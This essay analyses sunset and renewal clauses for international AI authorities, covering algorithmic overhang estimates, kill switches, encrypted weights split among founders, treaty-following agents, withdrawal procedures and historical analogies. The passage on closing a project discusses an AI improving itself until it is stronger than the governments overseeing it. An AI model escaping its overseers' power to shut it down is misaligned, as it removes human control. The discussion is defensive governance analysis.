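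Some evidence supports each of the three rates. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates a gain of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay the same. The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate about 6 times a year.

Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then measured how much computation alone adds to capability by comparing models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family shared training methods but used different amounts of computation. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. The estimates varied widely between the three families, so their range for g runs from 1, meaning no gain,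 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate, 16 to 60 times per year for models released between 2023 and 2025. This measures how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less computation, which is what matters for a state that wants to copy a known system. However, two years of data are a weak basis for a five-year forecast.

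*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, one for running models and three for training them. Its central figure is equivalent to a gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Over five years, that produces an overhang of about 100, with a range of 8 to 24,000. Because a fivefold uncertainty in the yearly rate compounds to 3,000-fold over that period, founders choosing the term can't know how dangerous a lapse would be.

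### How limits on research and chips would help

All these rates come from years when nobody limited AI development. Limits on the size of training runs might lower g, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that the improvements made between 2012 and 2023 add up to less than a hundredfold gain in small runs, while an earlier estimate for the whole field was 22,000-fold. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold a year for the earlier estimate.

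But an improvement that looks minor in small runs could be worth much more once large runs are legal again, so inspectors who measured g during the limit might underestimate the overhang. Progress is also uneven. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 scales (in logarithmic terms). A five-year term might or might not include a discovery of that kind.

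Capping the computation available to researchers would probably not slow them much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that a cap of eight Nvidia H100s, which are leading AI chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in its catalogue. If those innovations accounted for half of the progress, the yearly gain would fall from threefold to about 1.7-fold, and the five-year overhang from 243-fold to 16-fold. That is a big reduction, but it would require a cap far below what any leading laboratory uses.

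Limiting the research itself could do more. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time the total amount of research done doubles, and that research staff at leading laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that growth rate, all past research amounts to only about 1.2 years of work at the current pace, so limiting new research could have a large effect. The table applies his central estimates to a five-year limit, assuming that researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

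| Research during the limit | Growth in total research | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.4-fold a year | 74 times | About 100 times |
| Stays at its starting level | 5.3 times | About 6 times |
| Falls by nine-tenths | 1.4 times | About 1.5 times |

These figures are rough, because Tadepalli gives a wide range for the relationship and nobody has tested it under a treaty. But they suggest that an authority able to cut research by 90% could let its mandate lapse after five years without leaving much of an algorithmic overhang.

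Such a cut would be hard to enforce. Barnett suggests that governments could track AI researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a state recruited them for a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and states might not let inspectors into classified laboratories. Interviews would also achieve little if AI systems could do the research.

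Limits on chips would be easier to check, because a small number of factories make nearly all of the most advanced ones. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that governments could agree to cap the number of chips or power stations built each year. This would reduce the part of the overhang that comes from new hardware, but existing chips would remain.

### Safety research also accumulates

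Supporters of a temporary limit can reply that safety researchers would be working during those years too. Methods for testing and controlling AI would outlast the mandate just as better algorithms would.

They can also point out that the overhang is evidence that a lapse is worse than keeping the limits, but not that a temporary limit is worse than none. Without a limit, developers would have found the same improvements or more, and would already have built the systems that the treaty delayed.

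The overhang changes the speed of progress after the lapse. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone raise capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If that continued for five years under a limit, the first large training run after a lapse could gain 1.5 points without using more computation than before. This is nearly one and a half times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and developers would make the jump without having studied any model in between. The estimate's range of 0.1 to 0.5 points a year implies a jump of about half to two and a half times that difference.

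How well safety research could prepare for such a jump depends on which models it needs to study. Barnett's regime would let people keep using existing models, so researchers could study those in detail. But if the worst problems appear only in more capable models, five years of work on older ones might not help much. Researchers have no accepted estimate of yearly progress in safety research to compare with g.

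A temporary limit is therefore most defensible if it slows both training and capabilities research, and if safety researchers can learn what they need from the models it permits. Raising the limit in stages would also give them intermediate systems to study.

### Closing a project that is stronger than its members

If the mandate of a body that builds AI lapsed, someone would still control its data centres and model weights. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the organisation would own its models, and half of its computing power would be on American territory. The treaty does not specify who would take over the models and computing power if the members failed to agree on definitive arrangements. In practice, each host government could seize whatever was on its territory, which would give the United States half of the computing power.

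The members might also be unable to close the project if it had improved its own AI until it was stronger than they were. Tadepalli examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no new chips or human researchers. In his model, AI would have to take over research tasks fast enough, and better methods would have to increase the research each chip can do fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations.

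He warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the data are too poor to estimate one. His model also leaves out the need for chips for training and experiments, which could slow the acceleration. But his model gives founders no good reason to assume the members will still be stronger than the project when its mandate ends.

Forethought thinks a company's AGI project would be the easiest kind to stop, because the company's government starts with far more power and can monitor it. A project run by several governments would be the hardest for outsiders to stop, since it could control the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer rivals. International control makes a project more legitimate, but it would also leave fewer outsiders able to enforce the project's end date.

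Forethought would give each founder a kill switch, meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once the project has created AGI. A switch works only on the machines it is connected to, so it would not stop a copy of the model running elsewhere. The host government might also disconnect the switch.

A founder able to use a switch alone might shut down the project over an unrelated dispute. If each of the nine founders had a 1% chance a year of doing so, there would be about a 36% chance that at least one did within five years. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce this risk but make it harder to enforce an end date. Governments whose economies depended on the project's AI might also be unwilling to turn it off.

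Forethought's other safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, if this is technically feasible. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, so any four could block decryption. Each founder would count equally, so the United States could not unlock the weights alone despite holding 52% of the votes.

The project has to decrypt the weights to use them. Barnett notes that a developer could try to copy weights from its own secure hardware, and would find this much easier than an outside thief would. The American half of the data centres could also train a replacement by running for twice as long.

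Divided weights would enforce an end date better if the project needed new permission every month to keep its models running. The models would then stop unless six founders gave that permission, which would amount to a physically enforced renewal vote. This would work only if nobody had made an unlocked copy, so the founders would have to introduce the requirement before the project's AI became valuable enough to steal.

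### AI agents that obey a treaty

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, might help enforce an end date. The article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design their agents to follow instructions except where doing so would break a particular treaty. It presents this as a way for states to make promises that others can check without intrusively monitoring everything their agents do.

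A treaty could forbid AI agents to work for an AI authority after a set date unless the authority's members had renewed its mandate. If officials tried to keep the authority running without a renewal, its agents would refuse to help. This could matter a great deal for an authority that relied on AI for most of its research and security, because a few officials could not easily replace that labour.

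The agents would need a reliable way to learn whether the mandate had been renewed. Someone who could forge the record could keep the authority running or shut it down early. If the members disagreed about whether a vote was valid, the agents would have to interpret the treaty. The article discusses having the agents apply the ordinary rules of international law, or setting up special bodies to settle such questions. Whoever controlled those bodies could decide whether the authority had expired.

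The same method could make a bad authority almost impossible to remove. If its mandate had no end date, agents bound to the treaty might refuse to help a government that wanted to break away. A member with a veto over amendments could keep every state's agents bound to the original text. This is close to MacAskill's worry about AI that enforces commitments indefinitely.

Treaty-following agents would therefore strengthen whichever default the founders chose. The safer design would end the agents' duty to the authority when its mandate expires, and would let them help states lawfully amend or withdraw from the treaty. Even then, a state could secretly run agents not bound by the treaty. The article deals mainly with agents that states deploy and leaves aside those that private companies run.

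### Four clocks

Founders could measure an authority's term in calendar years or in the amount of computation done. They could also end it after an event, such as the arrival of AGI, or once some condition is met. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal, includes such a condition in its call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

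| Clock | Who would certify it | Who could gain from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Nobody needs to | Members who expect to be stronger after the deadline could stall renewal talks |
| Computation | Whoever monitors the chips | The authority, if it wants to survive |
| AGI | An expert committee | Members who benefit from the interim rules |
| Scientific consensus and public support | Scientific bodies, pollsters or governments | Anyone who wants the limits to stay |

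A term set in calendar years is hard to dispute, but it doesn't adjust for how fast AI is advancing. Suppose founders wanted to hold a renewal vote when the overhang reached 100. They would need a term of about eleven years if g were 1.5, a little over four if it were 3, and about two and a half if it were 6. They would have to choose the date before knowing which value of g was right.

MacAskill suggests that a mandate could instead end after a set amount of AI computation. If the world did one unit of computation in the first year and the amount doubled each year, a limit of 31 units would last five years. A second term of 31 units would last less than a year. Reviews would come more often as activity sped up, which founders would want if their rules were going out of date faster.

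Ending the mandate after a set amount of computation would work badly for a body that limits computation, because the stricter its limits, the longer its mandate would last. Its inspectors would probably do the counting, and the body would have a reason to underreport. Developers who wanted the limits to end could run pointless calculations to use up the allowance. Because the count would not be adjusted for better algorithms, a small amount of computation late in the term could also matter more than a large amount at the start.

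An event such as AGI may be closer to what founders care about, but much would depend on who certified it. Forethought's treaty does not specify who would appoint the expert committee that certifies AGI. Certification is not on the treaty's list of major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could presumably choose the experts with its own majority. It might want them to decide late, because the interim rules favour it and its partners would have to wait for the definitive ones. The project could also understate its progress, because it would know first what its AI could do. The treaty's fixed date of 2045 at least limits how long anyone could delay.

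A condition such as scientific consensus is safer for a limiting body, because the limits continue unless someone can show that the condition has been met. But the founders would need to decide which scientists count, how many may dissent and what they must agree on. They would also need to decide which countries' public support is required, since Americans and Chinese might disagree. Without such rules, a government that wanted to keep the limits could always find another reason why the condition had not been met, as happened with the sanctions on Iraq. AI companies might fund favourable research or campaigns to get the limits lifted early.

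Founders can combine a fixed end date with an event that ends the mandate, and the best combination depends on the body. Limits on dangerous AI could last until a fixed date or until scientists agree that lifting them is safe, whichever comes later. A project that builds AI could lose its mandate on a fixed date or when AGI arrives, whichever comes earlier. A body that did both would need a separate expiry rule for each job.

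### Constitutions that last a month or a year

Founders could start with a very short term and repeatedly decide how much more time they need, instead of choosing one term in advance. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, a short post he describes as unpolished, MacAskill (2025) imagines the leading country calling a global convention once someone has built AI that is aligned and about as capable as humans. Delegates would have a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, including rules on the rights of AI systems and the use of space. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again.

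He makes a similar proposal for a pause in AI development. A country that would never agree to stop for decades might agree to stop for a month. By the end of that month, its leaders might see that they needed another, and later several more. They would make each decision with better information than they have now, and with advice from more advanced AI.

MacAskill also warns that a government that was secure for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and then another forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". One reader, Jacob Watts, objected that a series of increasingly long-lasting constitutions could itself be a gradual form of lock-in. The rules for each renewal would have to prevent this, for example by barring the people in power from choosing the delegates who decide whether to keep them.

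Short terms also create many chances for a lapse. A one-month pause would need eleven monthly renewals to last a year. If each had a 95% chance of success, the pause would last the full year only 57% of the time. If members doubled the length at each renewal, the pause would need only three renewals to last fifteen months, and would have an 86% chance of doing so. But longer extensions might be harder to win. Another reader warned that opponents might resist even the first month because they could see it as the start of a very long pause.

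Very rapid AI progress would make all of these negotiations harder. Intelsat's definitive agreements took about two and a half years to negotiate. If AI methods became three times as efficient each year, they would become about sixteen times as efficient in that time. Forethought considers a much faster scenario, in which efficiency improves by five orders of magnitude in a year. AI methods would then become about 2.6 times as efficient in a month, slightly more than the gain over a whole year at Tadepalli's central estimate. An offer made in the first week of talks could no longer reflect who was strongest by the fourth.

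That is a good reason to pause development during the talks. The leading country could do this alone for as long as its lead lasted. If it were six months ahead, it could extend a one-month pause five times before its rivals caught up. After that, it would need its rivals to pause too, and they would know that the leading country was running out of time.

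## Clauses that keep the review and soften the deadline

Founders of an AI authority have options between letting its whole mandate end and letting it all continue. They can choose which powers end, when members vote, how many votes decide the matter and what remains afterwards.

These choices affect four kinds of failure: a bad body may survive, a good body may lapse, members may race to prepare for the end date, or one member may use its vote to extract concessions. The baseline for comparing the designs is an ordinary sunset clause, under which an authority with forty members expires after ten years unless two-thirds of them (27) vote to renew it.

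### Ending enforcement but keeping the monitors

An authority's power to forbid training runs could expire while its inspectors kept counting chips and visiting data centres. If some members then began a race, the others would at least see it start. The Iran nuclear deal similarly scheduled some of its extra monitoring to outlast the caps on enrichment. New START's limits and inspection rights, by contrast, expired on the same day.

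Seeing a race does not stop it, and a government that watched a rival start a dangerous training run might start one too. Inspectors also need access, and a state no longer bound by the limits may see no reason to keep admitting them. If the authority was abusive, its inspectors could still misuse what they learned about companies and governments.

### Voting before anyone has to prepare

If limits end on the last day of 2040 and a breakout takes two years to prepare, cautious states would start preparing by the beginning of 2039. A renewal vote in 2040 would therefore come too late, but one at the end of 2037 would come a year before they had to start.

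The lead time could be shorter for a state that already has the chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve months.

Members could also repeatedly extend the mandate well before it expired. If they voted in 2035 to move the end date from 2040 to 2045, and did the same every five years, they would always have five years left when they voted.

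The drawback is that if members refused renewal in 2037, they would know for three years that their cooperation was ending, and players in the laboratory experiments cooperated less as a known end approached. Members would also have to judge in 2037 whether they would need limits in the 2040s. A second vote before the end date would let them reverse a mistake, though some might then treat the first vote as a round of bargaining.

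Finke also expects developers to prepare for an end date, but he still recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. An extension would also need the parties' agreement, so a dispute could still end the limits on schedule.

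### Changing who has to win the vote

A clause could keep the authority going unless a majority of its forty members voted to end it. Closing it would then take 21 votes, whereas under the ordinary sunset clause 14 members could close it by refusing to renew.

Deciding by simple majority also makes the default less important. If 25 of 40 members want to close the authority, they win whether the vote is on closing it or renewing it. The default matters when members tie or abstain. Suppose 16 vote to close the authority, 10 vote to keep it and 14 abstain. It survives if closing it takes 21 votes, but it closes if renewing it takes 21.

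The World Trade Organization uses a stronger version of this rule for disputes. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Losing governments could no longer block rulings, but the United States stopped the system from working by refusing to approve new judges for the appeals body, which has had too few to hear cases since December 2019.

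The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI has a similar weakness. Its duration is unlimited, but the head of its technical body serves a four-year term, and the Executive Council adopts the budget by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore block the technical body's funding without leaving the treaty. A clause that continues a body's mandate by default also needs to continue its funding and appointments.

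Majority voting might also keep the most important states from joining. The United States and China would probably be reluctant to let smaller countries decide whether to lift limits on American and Chinese AI companies. If each could veto ending the mandate, either could keep it in force alone, a power called a reverse veto.

Founders could instead raise the majority required at each successive renewal, so that an older authority needs broader support. With forty members, 20 can block renewal if it needs a simple majority, 14 if it needs two-thirds and 11 if it needs three-quarters. This would prevent routine renewals of a body that nobody much values, but it would also give more leverage to anyone seeking concessions.

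Requiring a larger majority at each renewal makes most sense for a body that builds AI, because the body could become more dangerous as it gains power. For a body that limits AI, the overhang may grow each year, so a lapse after twenty years could do more harm than one after ten. In that case, making renewal harder over time would be a mistake.

International bodies with such a rule are hard to find, but Northern Ireland has a similar one. Its Assembly votes periodically on whether to keep certain EU trade rules. A simple majority keeps them for four years, while support from both unionists and nationalists keeps them for eight. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 48 to 36 to keep the rules, but without unionist support, so they remain for four years. A disputed arrangement therefore continues but comes up for another vote sooner.

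### Several end dates instead of one

If licensing, inspection, research controls and emergency powers expired in different years, one failed vote could not end them all. Suppose each renewal vote has a 5% chance of failing, independent of the others. A single vote on all four powers would create a 5% chance of losing everything. Separate votes would cut that chance to about one in 160,000, but raise the chance of losing at least one power to about 19%.

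Whether staggering the expiry dates is an improvement depends on how much the powers rely on each other. Limits on training are much less useful without inspectors. Security Council members faced a similar problem with sanctions on North Korea after Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them. Founders could stagger most powers but have inspection expire together with the limits it supports. A member seeking concessions could then threaten fewer powers at each vote, but it would have more opportunities to do so.

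If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of MIRI's treaty published to accompany a 2025 book, staggers the terms of council members rather than setting staggered expiry dates for powers. Ten of the council's fifteen members are elected for two-year terms, with half of the elected seats up for election each year. The council never expires, and no single election can replace all its members.

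### Europe's milk quotas

A limit can also loosen in stages before it ends. The European Union did this with its milk quotas, which capped production from 1984. According to Agriland's *10 things you need to know about milk quota abolition*, governments introduced the quotas for five years and then postponed their expiry several times. They settled the final date in 2003 and confirmed it in 2008, with a plan for a "soft landing" in 2015. Quotas then rose, mostly by 1% a year, to spare farmers a sudden change.

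The law also required two reviews before the quotas ended, as the European Commission (2010) explained in the first. The second, which the European Parliament's *Common organisation of agricultural markets (CMO)* (2012) summarises, found the phase-out on track. Farmers in many countries could buy the right to produce more milk for almost nothing, which suggested that the quotas no longer limited their production. The Commission expected deliveries in the final year to be about 6% below the total quota.

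Totals can hide countries where a limit still matters. In 2012 Ireland's agriculture minister told parliament that higher quotas were not keeping up with production, partly because farmers were looking ahead to a market without quotas (Oireachtas, 2012). In the last year before abolition, twelve countries exceeded their quotas by a combined 2.9 million tonnes, or about 2% of EU deliveries, according to Agence Europe's *Twelve states exceed 2014-2015 milk quotas* (2015). Their producers owed €818 million in fines, or about 28 cents per excess kilogram, which was at the bottom of the usual range of milk prices.

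Some farmers may have accepted the fines to have larger herds ready for April 2015. But the European Court of Auditors' *Exceptional support for EU milk producers in 2014–2016* (2021) also attributes the rise in production to good weather and high prices, and notes that some producers had paid fines in earlier years. From 2013 to 2015, deliveries rose by 7.7% across the EU and by 18% in Ireland. Prices then fell to a low of about 26 cents in 2016. The end of the quotas was not the only cause, since Russia had banned EU dairy products in 2014 and Chinese demand had slowed.

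Raising the limit gradually softened the end date in most of the EU but did not stop a rush where the limit still held producers back. An AI authority should expect a similar rush from its leading members. It would learn little about the two or three states most eager to build larger models from average computation use across forty states. If developers could trade permits for large training runs, a high permit price would show where demand was building.

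Suppose that when a limit on training ended, developers could immediately use 1,000 times as much computation as the limit allowed. Raising the limit fourfold a year for five years would reach about the same level, and researchers could study new models at each step. Finke also imagines a series of increases, each made after members had met some condition. The drawback is that riskier training would begin years before the end date. An AI authority also could not undo the training of a dangerous model, whereas the EU could buy up surplus milk powder after misjudging the market.

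### Duties that outlast the agreement

A *tail obligation* is a duty that continues for a set time after an agreement ends. Founders have to write it into the treaty, because international law normally releases the parties from their duties when a treaty ends. Texas similarly lets an abolished agency keep its powers for a year.

An AI treaty might require members to keep large chip clusters under monitoring and stay below the training limit for two years after the mandate expired. A two-year extension would have covered the fourteen-month gap between START I and its successor. It would also reduce the leverage of a member that blocked renewal to extract concessions, because the others would have two more years to respond. But if members never agreed on a replacement, they would prepare for the obligations to end two years later.

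The Energy Charter Treaty shows the risk of obligations that last long after a country withdraws. It protects foreign investors in energy and lets them bring claims against governments before arbitrators. Under Article 47, existing investments remain protected for twenty years after a country leaves. Lawyers often call this a sunset clause, although it prolongs the country's obligations.

Italy's withdrawal from the treaty took effect in January 2016. The following year Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a claim under the treaty because Italy had refused it permission to develop an offshore oil field. In 2022 arbitrators awarded the company about €190 million plus interest. A committee annulled the award in 2025 over a problem with one of the arbitrators, after Italy had spent eight years defending the claim.

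The long tail made sense because power stations and oil fields take decades to pay for themselves, and investors might not build them if protection could end after a year. Companies supplying chips to an international AI project could make the same argument. But if they won the same protection, then for twenty years any government that tightened safety rules might have to compensate them. A tail in an AI treaty should therefore cover duties that keep people safe, but not the profits of those who benefited from the old rules.

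### Leaving MIRI's treaty

The strictest termination rules in MIRI's treaty apply to a state that withdraws. A member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the technical body and council members confirm that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves.

The departing state must give up its equipment for making advanced chips and every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It can either permanently disable the equipment and clusters or move them out of its territory, into custody that the Executive Council approves. After leaving, it could still face sanctions. The treaty would also let members sabotage or bomb its AI facilities as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was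 trying to build superintelligence.

A state that followed this procedure would have less computing power than it had as a member, since members may keep large clusters in monitored facilities. A small state with few chips might comply to avoid punishment. But a state leaving to build a forbidden system would, by complying, give up the means to build it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

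The United States and China seem even less likely to comply, because each would have to let its main rival help decide what happened to its chips and factories. Under the two-member council, a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) also needs both governments' consent, so a departing power could refuse one during its notice period. In the book's version, a majority of the fifteen-member council can order an inspection, but soldiers could still turn the inspectors away.

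The procedure might be useful even if a departing state ignored it. A refusal to hand over chips would break the treaty months before the withdrawal took effect, and the other members would have less reason to argue about the state's intentions. Members could also make compliance less voluntary. Scher and colleagues suggest mutual kill switches, chips that stop working without regular approval from several governments, or data centres in third countries. Members would have to set these up while they still all wanted the treaty to last.

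Finke recommends only four months' notice so that the leading members could leave in time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up with them. If no outsider could catch up, he would not include a withdrawal clause at all. MIRI's long notice would hinder the quick exit Finke wants to allow, because its purpose is to stop anyone, including a former member, from racing.

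### Thirty days for an emergency change

MIRI's treaty does use expiry for one power. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training, the size of the chip clusters that members must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research, but these emergency changes expire after thirty days.

If researchers discovered a method that made clusters of 16 chips dangerous, the director-general could lower the threshold to four that day. Without the council's approval, the threshold would return to 16 after thirty days, but every other limit would remain. Founders can safely set a much shorter term for this power than for the whole mandate, because the ordinary rules return when the power expires, whereas no rules would remain if the mandate expired.

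The rule would still fail if the danger was real and a council member disagreed. Either the United States or China could block approval, and a developer could then wait a month for the old threshold to return. The book's version is less vulnerable to this because its council would try for 24 hours to reach consensus and then decide by a majority of those voting. With the minimum of ten members present, six votes could be enough.

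A director-general might also try to avoid the time limit by reissuing the same change on day 31, which neither draft expressly forbids. Founders could require new evidence before a second use.

Ordinary updates need their own timetable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes proposals to review computation thresholds at least once a year or as often as every couple of months.

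### How the designs compare

The table judges each design against the ordinary ten-year sunset clause.

| Design | A bad body survives | A good body lapses | Members race to the date | One member extracts concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring outlasts enforcement | Slightly more likely | Does less harm | Easier to see | Slightly harder |
| Early renewal vote | Slightly more likely, as the evidence is older | Less likely if members can vote again | Less likely if they renew, more likely if they refuse | Little change |
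| Continuation unless a majority ends it | More likely | Much less likely | Less likely | Harder |
| Rising majority for renewal | Less likely | More likely | More likely | Easier |
| Staggered end dates | Little change | Total lapse less likely, partial lapse more likely | Spread over several dates | Smaller demands, made more often |
| Gradual phase-out | Little change | Less sudden | Less to gain on the last day | Little change |
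| Tail obligations | Lasts as long as the tail | Does less harm | Happens later | Harder |

Most of the designs that protect a good authority would also help a bad one. Combining several of them can make this worse.

### A model clause and three tests

A clause for an authority that limits AI might read:

> The Authority's powers to license and restrict AI training last for ten years. In the seventh year, after an independent review, the members vote on whether to end them. If more than half of all members vote to end them, the powers expire after the tenth year, and the Authority monitors AI chips for three more years. Otherwise the powers continue for another ten years. The last agreed budget and appointments remain in force until members replace them.

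First, the clause works well if the authority is useful but one member is hostile. That member would need 20 others to vote with it, rather than the 13 it would need under the ordinary sunset clause, and it could not cut off the authority's funding by blocking the budget. It could still withdraw or refuse to obey, which would do serious damage if it was a leading AI state, but it would have to do so openly.

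In another case, the authority is useful but some members are preparing to race. If fewer than 21 members vote to end its powers, there is no approaching end date to prepare for. If 21 or more do, the other members get three years' warning and then three years of monitoring. That is longer than a two-year breakout lead time, but the warning might also lead them to start preparing. The clause would help them see a race coming, but it could not prevent one.

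The clause works worst when the authority is abusive and its strongest member defends it. For example, inspectors might harass that member's competitors and ignore that member's own companies. The strongest member needs only 19 others to support the authority or abstain, and it might win them over by offering access to chips or threatening their trade. Even if the other 20 voted to end the authority's powers, they would continue. Under the ordinary sunset clause, 14 opponents could end them.

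The critics would then have to wait until year seventeen for another vote. If the abuse began in year eight, just after the first vote, the powers could not expire until year twenty. Meanwhile, the provision that protected a useful authority's budget would also keep an abusive authority funded and its director in office.

Founders could reduce this problem by borrowing Northern Ireland's approach. The powers could continue for ten years if two-thirds of members actively supported them, and for four years if not. The 20 critics would then get another vote in year eleven instead of year seventeen. However, a useful but controversial authority would also face more frequent votes, and each vote would give members another reason to prepare for the authority's end.

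They could also reverse the default, so that the powers would end unless 21 members voted to keep them. The 20 critics would then win at the first vote. But a useful authority could lapse because too many of its supporters missed the vote. That danger is much greater for a body that limits AI than for one that builds it.
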